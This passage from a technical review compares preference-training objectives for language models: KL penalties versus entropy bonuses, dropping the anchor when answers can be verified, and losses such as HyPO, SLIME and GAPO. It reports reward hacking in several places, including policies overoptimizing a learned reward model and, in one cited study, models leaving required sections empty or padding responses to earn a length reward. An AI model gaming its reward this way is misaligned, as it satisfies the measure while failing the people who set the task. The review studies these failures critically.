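| 1B | KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Win rate of about 50–55% when well tuned |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimized at every β |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ | Stable, with reasonably strong win rates |
| 1B | None | 10⁻⁷ | Win rate of about 50% |
| 2.8B | KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Strong results |
| 2.8B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Overoptimized at every β, never better than the SFT model |

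With an entropy bonus and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter SFT model won 30–35% of comparisons, but it did about as well without the bonus. The low learning rate was enough to keep this model stable for one epoch.

The model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, a twentieth of the rate that worked with the KL penalty. For the largest model, Çağatan and Akgün report that the KL divergence from the SFT model grew roughly linearly, without an immediate collapse.

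The failures therefore don't follow a simple trend with model size. One possible reason is that each size had its own reward model, and the one for the 2.8-billion-parameter policy may have had errors that were easier to exploit. The KL penalty could have kept the policy away from those errors. The pattern could also be due to chance, because Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once.

The amount of drift didn't predict failure either. The two smaller models ended their low-rate runs at almost the same KL divergence from their SFT models, but only the larger one collapsed. A developer therefore can't expect to keep every model safe by stopping training at the same divergence.

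The KL penalty did not guarantee stability. Çağatan and Akgün also show a KL run that overoptimized, even though it differed from a successful run only in its β. They found that small changes in β could have large effects and each model needed its own value. But with a well-tuned penalty, the divergence grew at first and then almost stopped growing, which never happened with the entropy bonus.

### Why the entropy bonus doesn't hold the policy back

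An invented example shows what the entropy bonus lacks. Suppose the policy has learned a strange style of summary that the reward model overrates. Each summary below has 50 tokens, and β is 0.05 for both terms.

| | Ordinary summary | Strange summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 1 | 4 |
| Policy log-probability | −50 | −50 |
| Reference log-probability | −52 | −150 |
| Total reward with KL penalty | 0.9 | −1.0 |
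| Total reward with entropy bonus | 1.05 | 4.05 |

With the KL penalty, the ordinary summary scores higher, because the strange one is far more likely under the policy than under the reference model. The entropy bonus depends only on the policy's probabilities and is the same for both summaries, so with it the strange one still scores higher by 3.

The bonus can also reward bad responses, because it grows as a response's probability falls, whether the response is a good summary phrased in a new way or nonsense. During training, the bonus shrank and then settled in the successful runs but kept growing in the overoptimized ones. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that entropy makes reward hacking worse.

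Rising entropy could equally be a symptom of the failure, because a policy that has drifted into odd text may spread its probability over many continuations whatever caused the drift. The bonus was also small in many runs. Two summaries with average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.2 differ by 0.02 in total reward at β = 0.05, and by 0.2 at β = 0.5. Runs with a low β were therefore close to training with no added term, at least until the policy had drifted a long way.

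To test whether the term had a causal role, Çağatan and Akgün reversed its sign so that it penalized entropy. The 1-billion-parameter model at 10⁻⁶, which had failed in every run with the bonus, now trained stably at β = 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.05, its win rate was competitive with that of the KL penalty. This suggests that the sign matters, but the effect is surprising for such a small term and needs repeating with other random seeds.

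With the reversed term, no value of β gave the 2.8-billion-parameter model a stable improvement. Values below 0.05 stalled the reward, while values of 0.1 and above led to overoptimization. The smaller model showed nearly the opposite pattern: 0.01 restrained it too little, and values from 0.2 upwards stalled learning. Penalizing entropy evidently can't reliably replace the KL penalty, and it doesn't fully explain the failures with the bonus.

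They also checked whether the optimizer caused the failure. Their training used PPO's clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set fraction since the policy generated the batch. With the KL penalty, the divergence between one policy and the next stayed bounded, even in runs that later overoptimized. With the entropy bonus, it kept growing. Cutting the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 didn't prevent the 2.8-billion-parameter model from failing. Clipping has a limited effect because the first update on each batch starts from an unchanged policy and is never clipped, and many small updates in the same direction can add up to a large drift.

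Entropy bonuses have also caused problems outside language models. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) found that in control tasks, the bonus helps exploration and robustness but can mislead training when a task requires precise actions. Those failures occurred with a fixed reward. The summarization models had the further problem that their learned reward was wrong in places.

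### Why SimPO can still work offline

Çağatan and Akgün offer two reasons why SimPO avoids this failure. It trains on a fixed dataset, so the responses it learns from stay ordinary, and it has a target margin γ, which they compare to the limited margin that a reference model supplies in DPO. They don't think a low learning rate is the whole explanation, since one published SimPO run on Llama 3 used a higher rate than DPO did.

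Their experiments mainly concern the margin and provide only weak support for it. A larger γ made overoptimization worse in their SimPO runs, and models trained with γ = 0 in the original SimPO experiments still beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The margin may improve results, but it probably isn't what keeps SimPO stable.

The fixed dataset is a more plausible safeguard, because it keeps the policy's own output, however strange, out of the training data. Çağatan and Akgün didn't run a test that changed only the source of the responses. A direct test would train one model with SimPO on a fixed set of pairs and another on pairs the current policy had just written, with the same reward model ranking both.

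Such a test would also control for a difference between the losses. SimPO's push on a pair fades as the policy separates the two responses. In RLOO, the push on a sampled response depends on how its reward compares with those of the other samples, and doesn't fade just because the response has become more probable. SimPO and the online runs may share a theoretical optimum, but the fading push can stop SimPO well before it gets there.

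All of these results come from one summarization task and one family of small, old models. Çağatan and Akgün write that the cost of online training ruled out broader tests. The judge was a language model, though they base their main claims on training measurements such as KL divergence. The results are good evidence that an entropy bonus can fail where a KL penalty works, but they can't show how often this would happen with current chat models.

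### Dropping the penalty when answers can be checked

In many reasoning tasks, a program can check the answer, so developers don't need a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) defines a verifiable reward as 1 if the reasoning is correct or the code runs properly, and 0 otherwise. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for this kind of training, compares each response with others to the same prompt, as RLOO does. Its original objective includes a KL penalty.

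In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the KL penalty. They argue that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, whereas a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far. Their model, trained from Qwen2.5-32B, reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 30% for their basic GRPO run and 47% for an earlier DeepSeek model trained from the same base. This is a strong result for training without a KL penalty, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing the penalty. The paper attributes the 20-point gain over GRPO to five other changes, which it added one at a time.

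In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used PPO with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, and report stable training on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their model scored higher than DeepSeek's on three benchmarks, with the same base model and a tenth of the training steps. *UloRL* (2025), a method for very long outputs, also omits the KL penalty, following DAPO. REINFORCE++ and the Kimi team's method kept it, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

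Three direct tests found that the penalty did little good or held training back:

- *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) compared GRPO with and without the penalty on Qwen3-1.7B. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.48% before training to 53.37% with the penalty and 53.97% without it.
- In the second stage of a run described in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a penalty with β = 0.001 pulled the policy back until it nearly matched the reference model, and AIME scores stopped improving much.
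- *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports better performance with a coefficient of 0.0001 than with 0.001.

The Skywork result involves the same pull towards the reference model that protected the summarization models. In summarization, distance from the reference was a sign that the reward might be wrong, but when a model was learning to reason, much of that distance came from its improvement.

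### Why a verifier changes the need for an anchor

A reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on, which is one reason for the KL penalty. A verifier that compares a final answer with the known solution doesn't have this weakness. If the correct answer is 19, a response ending in 19 gets the reward even if its reasoning is unlike anything the base model would write, so drift in the wording doesn't make the check less accurate.

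This holds only if the check is reliable, and both teams worked to make it so. Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was an integer. When the original answer was 11 − 2√6, for example, the new problem asked for the answer in the form k − m√n and then for the value of k + m + n, which is 19. Hu and colleagues left out proofs and multiple-choice questions, which their rules couldn't check well. They also rewarded only correct answers, not format, and argue that such a simple reward leaves no room for hacking.

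That claim is too strong for rule-based rewards in general. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes models that were supposed to write down their observations before answering spatial questions, but left that section empty and answered anyway. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses earned it by repeating empty sections. The rules worked as written, but they didn't measure the behaviour the researchers wanted.

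Entropy also behaved differently with verifiable rewards. In Yu and colleagues' first GRPO runs, entropy fell too fast, so the sampled answers to some questions became nearly identical. They raised the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens could gain probability more easily, and found that a slow rise in entropy went with better performance. In their experience, very high entropy often came with gibberish and repetition. More variety gives a model more chances to find a correct solution, and a verifier can check which attempts are correct. With a flawed reward model, more variety also produces more responses that the reward model scores too highly.

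### Where training still collapsed

A reliable reward doesn't ensure stable training. In the visual-spatial experiments, training collapsed easily without the KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.0001 prevented this. The researchers suggest that the type of problem may be responsible, so results from mathematics may not carry over to every task with checkable answers.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports another failure, in which GRPO without a KL term got worse during training when rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task. The models were trained from scratch with no reference model, so the KL term measured their distance from the policy that had generated the latest batch. It limited how far the policy moved while reusing that batch, not over the whole run. This result supports controlling the size of updates, which doesn't require a frozen reference model.

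*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the KL penalty for long training runs, arguing that it sustains entropy and limits overfitting to misleading rewards. But as the policy moves away from the reference, the penalty can dominate the loss and leave little room for improvement, so the method periodically resets the reference policy.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, used the KL penalty for only part of the training of a trillion-parameter model. They kept it for stability in the first stage, when the base model was learning to reason. The model still produced long, redundant solutions, so they selected the shortest correct ones, cut the redundant passages and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. They dropped the penalty in the next stage of reinforcement learning because they thought the fine-tuned model was a strong enough starting point and the penalty would only restrict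 further exploration.

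## Objectives that put part of the anchor back

Researchers who train on fixed preference pairs have also looked for a loss that compromises between keeping the anchor and dropping it. Some keep the reference model but limit its influence. Others remove it and add a different safeguard, such as an SFT term or a floor on token probabilities.

Two pairs help compare these proposals. The first is the example used throughout, which the policy ranks wrongly. The second is a new, invented pair that both models rank correctly. The numbers in parentheses are per-token averages.

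| | Tokens | Policy log-probability | Reference log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, preferred | 20 | −24 (−1.2) | −26 (−1.3) |
| First pair, dispreferred | 10 | −10 (−1.0) | −11 (−1.1) |
| Second pair, preferred | 20 | −16 (−0.8) | −18 (−0.9) |
| Second pair, dispreferred | 20 | −26 (−1.3) | −24 (−1.2) |

### Using the reference only where it agrees with the label

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* finds fault with both DPO and its reference-free rivals. When the reference model strongly favours the worse response, the policy can improve on the reference while still ranking the pair wrongly, and DPO's push fades too early. The paper calls this "premature satisfaction". But it also argues that dropping the reference model gives up a source of stability. Its method, HyPO (short for hybrid DPO), therefore keeps the reference model's preference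 when it matches the label and otherwise replaces it with zero:

L_HyPO = −log σ( β [ log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) − max(0, Δ_ref) ] ), where Δ_ref = log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)

For the first pair, Δ_ref is −15, so HyPO sets it to zero and the loss is the same as CPO's preference term. For the second pair, Δ_ref is 6 and the loss is the same as DPO's. With β = 0.1, the weights that multiply each pair's gradient are:

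| | First pair (ranked wrongly) | Second pair (ranked correctly) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| CPO's preference term | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| HyPO | 0.80 | 0.40 |

HyPO always gives a pair the larger of the weights that the other two losses would give it, so its updates are never weaker than theirs. This is an odd way to restore stability. The part of the reference that it keeps sets a target margin for each pair rather than limiting the updates.

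HyPO also treats differences in length as preferences. It compares total log-probabilities, so in many of the pairs where the reference model seems to favour the wrong response, the preferred response is simply longer. Setting Δ_ref to zero for these pairs removes DPO's partial correction for length where it matters most. The researchers avoided length normalization because they found it sensitive to hyperparameters.

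The scores are consistent with this concern. With Mistral-Instruct, HyPO's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 47.9%, but its length-controlled rate was 38.9%. DPO's raw rate (31.4%) was lower than its length-controlled rate (35.1%).

The cleanest test used the same Llama-3-Base SFT checkpoint and settings for HyPO and DPO. HyPO raised the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%, and it won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO. Training time differed by about 1%.

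The paper's main results come from a stronger recipe. It adds a fixed extra margin and uses a model already trained with SimPO as the reference. The ablation gives these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 40.9% |
| SimPO | 30.7% | 46.0% |
| HyPO with the extra margin only | 29.3% | 45.3% |
| HyPO with the SimPO-trained reference only | 33.2% | 47.4% |
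| HyPO with both | 34.7% | 49.5% |

HyPO beat SimPO only when it had a SimPO-trained model to build on. The full recipe therefore requires a SimPO run first, so the claim that HyPO needs no more computation than DPO applies only to the basic version. That version reached 28.8% on Llama-3-Base, 4.5 points above DPO and 1.9 below SimPO.

Nor did HyPO protect arithmetic. The paper reports that HyPO maintained or improved performance on every downstream task relative to its baselines, but the GSM8K scores don't support this:

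| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 34.6 | 44.1 | 50.3 | 74.8 |
| DPO | 31.5 | 41.6 | 54.7 | 73.5 |
| SimPO | 35.0 | 39.8 | 50.4 | 71.3 |
| HyPO | 31.8 | 40.6 | 49.7 | 70.3 |

HyPO scored lower than the starting model in all four setups, although the difference on Llama-3-Base is within the noise. It also scored lower than SimPO in three of them.

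The researchers also acknowledge that HyPO may amplify labeling errors. When a label is wrong but the reference model ranks the two responses correctly, DPO's weaker push toward the label is an advantage, whereas HyPO overrides the reference model.

### Mixing the reference with a fixed margin

RainbowPO keeps the reference model for every pair but reduces its influence. Zhao and colleagues see SimPO's target margin γ as a stand-in for a reference model. They mix the SFT model with an imaginary model that gives every pair the same margin, and use the result as the reference.

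The effect is easiest to see if the mixture is a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities. Let m be the share given to the SFT model. The loss for a pair is then

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − [ m γ_ref + (1 − m) γ ] ),

where γ_ref is now the length-normalized version of DPO's margin for the pair. With m = 1 this is length-normalized DPO, and with m = 0 it is SimPO. At β = 2 and γ = 1.6, the two pairs get these gradient weights:

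| m | Threshold, first pair | Weight, first pair | Threshold, second pair | Weight, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (length-normalized DPO) | −0.4 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| 0 (SimPO) | 1.6 | 0.88 | 1.6 | 0.65 |

An equal mixture makes the first pair's negative threshold positive but keeps it lower than the second pair's. This reduces the problem that HyPO addresses while still using the reference model for every pair. The mixture is better understood as a compromise between two thresholds, because the constant-margin model, like AlphaDPO's uniform reference, isn't a reference model in DPO's sense.

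On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RainbowPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 51.66% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.40% for SimPO's best result in the same study. Mixing the references doesn't account for all of the improvement, because RainbowPO also includes a factor that scales the loss differently for each prompt. Zhao and colleagues report that removing any of the method's components lowered the score.

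RainbowPO is one of the few proposals of this kind that another team has tested. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* includes it among the baselines, with these length-controlled win rates:

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 27.3% | 38.4% | 30.7% | 46.0% |
| RainbowPO | 28.4% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 46.7% |

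RainbowPO scored higher than SimPO in two setups and lower in two. The comparison may understate what RainbowPO can do, because the team tuned each baseline over only a few settings and RainbowPO has more hyperparameters to tune than SimPO. But these results show no reliable advantage for RainbowPO.

### Why an SFT term can act as an anchor

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) makes a theoretical case for the SFT term, which its subtitle calls "implicitly an adversarial regularizer".

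A preference dataset is compatible with many reward functions, which may disagree about responses unlike those in the data. A cautious developer could choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. Imagine an adversary who picks the reward r to make the policy look as bad as possible compared with a baseline set of responses, b. The adversary also pays a cost, L_pref(r), for contradicting the observed preferences. The developer then solves

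max over π, min over r, of L_pref(r) + η { E_π[r] − E_b[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) },

where L_pref is the negative log-likelihood of the preferences under the Bradley-Terry model and η sets the weight of the comparison.

1. Swap the order, so that the adversary chooses r first and the policy responds.
2. The policy's best response is the optimum from the DPO derivation, π_r, for which E[r] − β KL(π_r ‖ π_ref) equals β log Z(x).
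3. Write the reward as r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x) and substitute it into E_b[r]. The terms with Z(x) cancel, which leaves −β E_b[log π_r(y|x)] plus a constant.
4. Under the same substitution, L_pref becomes the DPO loss. The adversary's problem is now to minimize the DPO loss plus ηβ times the average of −log π(y|x) over the baseline responses.

If the baseline responses are the preferred ones in the dataset, the added part is the SFT term. Besides encouraging imitation, the SFT term therefore makes the policy behave as if responses without support in the data might have low rewards.

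The same steps with a uniform reference give CPO's loss. This helps with the gibberish problem under a uniform prior, because an adversary can give gibberish a very low reward without contradicting any label, and the objective then doesn't favor a policy that produces it.

The argument assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is among the candidates. Swapping the order in step 1 is safe if the candidate rewards form a convex, bounded set, but the rewards that a neural network can represent may not form such a set. Training must also come close to the optimum, and one epoch may not be enough.

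The data must also contain enough comparisons to show that a good kind of answer is better than the baseline. Otherwise the adversary can give that kind of answer a low reward too, and the cautious policy will avoid it. This could explain why adding an SFT term to SimPO restored arithmetic performance but removed much of the gain in chat.

The derivation does not determine the weight η, and experiments suggest that the best value depends on the task. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* added an SFT term to DPO on Llama-3-Base with five weights from 0.01 to 0.5. The best weight, 0.03, raised the length-controlled win rate from 24.3% to 26.1% and left the raw win rate at 21.9%. That weight was chosen by its AlpacaEval 2 score, so even this small gain may be slightly inflated. In the X-ALMA translation experiments, by contrast, adding an SFT term prevented a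 near-total collapse of DPO.

### A floor under token probabilities

Afanasyev and Iov (2026) note in *SLIME* that a loss based on the gap between two responses can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. They also worry that pushing the rejected response's probability down too far could damage grammar or formatting that good answers need, since rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct. X-ALMA's adaptive rejection is also meant to avoid this second problem.

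SLIME has no reference model and adds together three losses. The paper's main text writes them with total log-probabilities, but its appendix averages over tokens, and margins of 1.0 and 1.5 make sense only for averages. Let Δ be the preferred response's average log-probability minus the dispreferred one's. The parts are:

- an SFT term, −0.1 × the preferred response's average log-probability
- a floor for the dispreferred response, 0.1 × the average over its tokens of softplus(−log π_θ(token) − 1.25)^2.5, where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z)
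- a preference term, max(0, 1.5 − Δ) × σ(−2.5 (Δ − 1.0))

The floor penalizes likely tokens very little and very unlikely ones heavily. A token with a log-probability of −1 adds 0.025 to the sum that is averaged, while a token at −6 adds 4.9. The preference term becomes zero once Δ reaches 1.5, whereas SimPO's gradient shrinks but never reaches zero.

In the first pair, Δ is −0.2, and the preference term pushes the two averages apart with a strength of 1.14. In the second, Δ is 0.5 and the strength is 1.21. SLIME therefore pushes almost equally hard on both, whereas SimPO would push harder on the first, which the model ranks wrongly. When Δ passes 1.5, only the SFT term and the floor remain, and both raise probabilities.

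The floor also limits how far a rejected response can fall. Suppose the preferred response in the first pair stays at an average log-probability of −1.2, and the tokens of the rejected response all have equal probability. The downward push from the preference term then balances the upward push from the floor when the rejected response's average reaches about −2.55, a token probability of about 0.08.

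The SFT term is a weaker safeguard. When both total log-probabilities in the first pair fall by 10, SLIME's loss drops from about 1.76 to 1.33 because, as with SimPO, the two responses differ in length. Unlike SimPO, SLIME penalizes an equal fall in both average log-probabilities, and a fall of 0.5 in each raises the loss to about 1.85.

Afanasyev and Iov fine-tuned three small base models on a third of UltraFeedback, then trained them on the rest with each preference loss, using LoRA. On Arena-Hard, they compared the models' answers with those of Google's Gemma3-4B-it, because the usual baseline was too strong for models of this size.

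| | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, SFT | 4.56 | 7.5% |
| + DPO | 4.92 | 11.1% |
| + SimPO | 4.22 | 7.6% |
| + SLIME | 5.49 | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 5.40 | 32.1% |
| + DPO | 5.30 | 39.0% |
| + SimPO | 5.72 | 25.8% |
| + SLIME | 5.93 | 39.8% |
| Gemma3-4B, SFT | 4.71 | 7.6% |
| + DPO | 5.15 | 11.8% |
| + SimPO | 5.03 | 0.7% |
| + SLIME | 6.15 | 13.1% |

SLIME had the highest MT-Bench score after preference training on all three models. On Arena-Hard, the results for SLIME and DPO are too close to show which is better, and DPO scored higher on Llama. The paper's claim that SLIME consistently outperformed DPO on both benchmarks is therefore too strong.

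SimPO's collapse on Gemma is hard to interpret. Afanasyev and Iov take it as evidence that the model unlearned good responses, but they report only benchmark scores, not the log-probabilities that would show whether it did. They give SimPO's γ as 0.2 without stating β. If they used DPO's value of 0.1, the target gap would be 2, and the typical token in the preferred response would have to be 7.4 times as probable as the typical token in the rejected one. The SimPO paper's own settings correspond to a ratio between 1.1 and 2.2.

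Afanasyev and Iov's ablation on Gemma suggests that the SFT term contributes more than the floor. Removing the SFT term lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, while removing the floor lowered it to 5.74. The smaller drop may be noise. When they varied the exponent in the floor, the score went from 5.70 at 1.0 to 5.86, 5.76, 6.15 and 5.66 at higher values, with no clear trend. They used a single random seed, so the exponent they chose may have scored highest by chance.

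### A nearby copy of the policy as the anchor

Another proposal, geometric anchor preference optimization (GAPO), replaces the frozen reference with a slightly degraded copy of the current policy, which changes as the policy does. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Learning Where It Matters* that a fixed reference becomes a poor guide as the policy changes, while a loss without one lets the policy drift unchecked. They also worry about mislabelled pairs.

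For each batch, GAPO works in these steps:

1. Compute M, the preferred response's average log-probability minus the dispreferred one's, for every pair.
2. Find the small change in the weights that lowers the batch's average M the fastest, and apply it to get the anchor. The size of the change, ρ, is 0.05 in the main experiments.
3. Compute M for every pair again under the anchor. The drop, Γ, is the anchor gap.
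4. Restore the weights and minimize −log σ(βΓ − γ), treating the anchor's values as constants.

The gradient raises M for each pair with weight β σ(γ − βΓ), so pairs whose margin collapses under the small change get less weight. Cho and colleagues reason that such fragile preferences are more likely to come from noise or superficial features.

This weight doesn't depend on whether the policy ranks the pair correctly. Suppose β = 2.5 and γ = 0.1, one of the paper's settings, and the change lowers M by 0.1 in both example pairs, from −0.2 to −0.3 in the first and from 0.5 to 0.4 in the second. Leaving out the common factor β, GAPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.46, while SimPO with the same settings would give them 0.65 and 0.24. If the change lowered M by 0.8, GAPO's weight would be 0.13 for either pair.

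GAPO therefore lacks the feature that makes SimPO's gradient shrink once the policy has separated a pair. Its anchor also doesn't keep the policy near the starting model, because the anchor is always a small step from the current policy. In effect, GAPO filters the training data, and its loss restrains the policy less than the word "anchor" suggests.

GAPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, with 35.7% against 32.1% on Mistral-Instruct, 47.4% against 44.7% on Llama-3-Instruct, and 22.9% against 22.0% on Llama-3-Base. Cho and colleagues repeated the Mistral comparison with three more random seeds, which few papers on these objectives do. GAPO averaged 34.5% and SimPO 31.4%, and GAPO's worst run beat SimPO's best. GAPO also kept more arithmetic ability than SimPO, with GSM8K scores of 40.3% against 36.6% on Mistral-Instruct and 56.0% against 53.0% on Llama-3-Base.

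GAPO takes twice as long to train as SimPO, which cancels the time saved by dropping the reference model. Two epochs of SimPO, which take as long as one of GAPO, reached 33.0%, so the extra time alone doesn't explain the gain. SimPO with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a simpler existing technique, reached 34.9%. That is within the variation between seeds of GAPO's 35.7%, though it scored lower on Arena-Hard and GSM8K. SAM computes each update at slightly worsened weights, to favour solutions that small weight changes don't make much worse. Much of the benefit in chat may therefore come from testing the policy under small changes, regardless of how the loss uses the result.

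The evidence on noisy labels is mixed. Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random. By the end of training, GAPO gave flipped pairs 16.9% less weight on average than clean ones. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30.1% were flipped, so most of the pairs that GAPO discounted were correctly labelled. With the flipped labels, Mistral-Instruct scored 27.8% when trained with GAPO and 25.1% with SimPO. The noise lowered GAPO's score by 7.9 points and SimPO's by 7.0.

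In one experiment on drift, Cho and colleagues ranked the training pairs by anchor gap at the SFT checkpoint and trained SimPO on the lowest-gap 30%, a random 30% or the highest-gap 30%. The KL divergence from the SFT model was 0.056, 0.180 and 0.197 respectively, while accuracy on held-out pairs stayed between 61.0% and 62.1%. Low-gap pairs produce smaller gradients, so we would expect the policy to move less, and a lower learning rate might have the same effect. Cho and colleagues don't report how far a policy trained with GAPO drifts.

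### What each change restores

The proposals bring back different parts of what the reference model did in DPO:

| | Threshold that varies by pair | Direct support for the preferred response | Penalty for distance from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPO | Yes, but never below zero | No | No |
| RainbowPO | Yes, at reduced strength | No | No |
| DPO with an SFT term | Yes | Yes | No |
| SLIME | No | Yes, plus a floor for the dispreferred response | No |
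| GAPO | Yes, from a copy that moves with the policy | No | No |

These losses, like DPO's, don't directly limit how far the policy moves overall. SLIME's floor, like an SFT term, acts only on responses in the dataset. To protect an ability that the preference data don't cover, such as arithmetic, a developer would have to add examples of it, lower the learning rate or measure the KL divergence on separate text during training.

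The results for HyPO, SLIME and GAPO, all published in February 2026, come from the teams that proposed them, and the scores are hard to compare across papers. For Llama-3-Base on AlpacaEval 2, the GAPO paper, *Learning Where It Matters*, gives the same baseline scores as the original SimPO paper, 18.2% for DPO and 22.0% for SimPO. HyPO's developers obtained 24.3% for DPO and 30.7% for SimPO with the same type of model and the same two datasets. Their DPO baseline is therefore higher than GAPO's own score of 22.9%, and the 8.7-point difference between the two SimPO baselines is larger than any gain over SimPO that either team reports on AlpacaEval 2.
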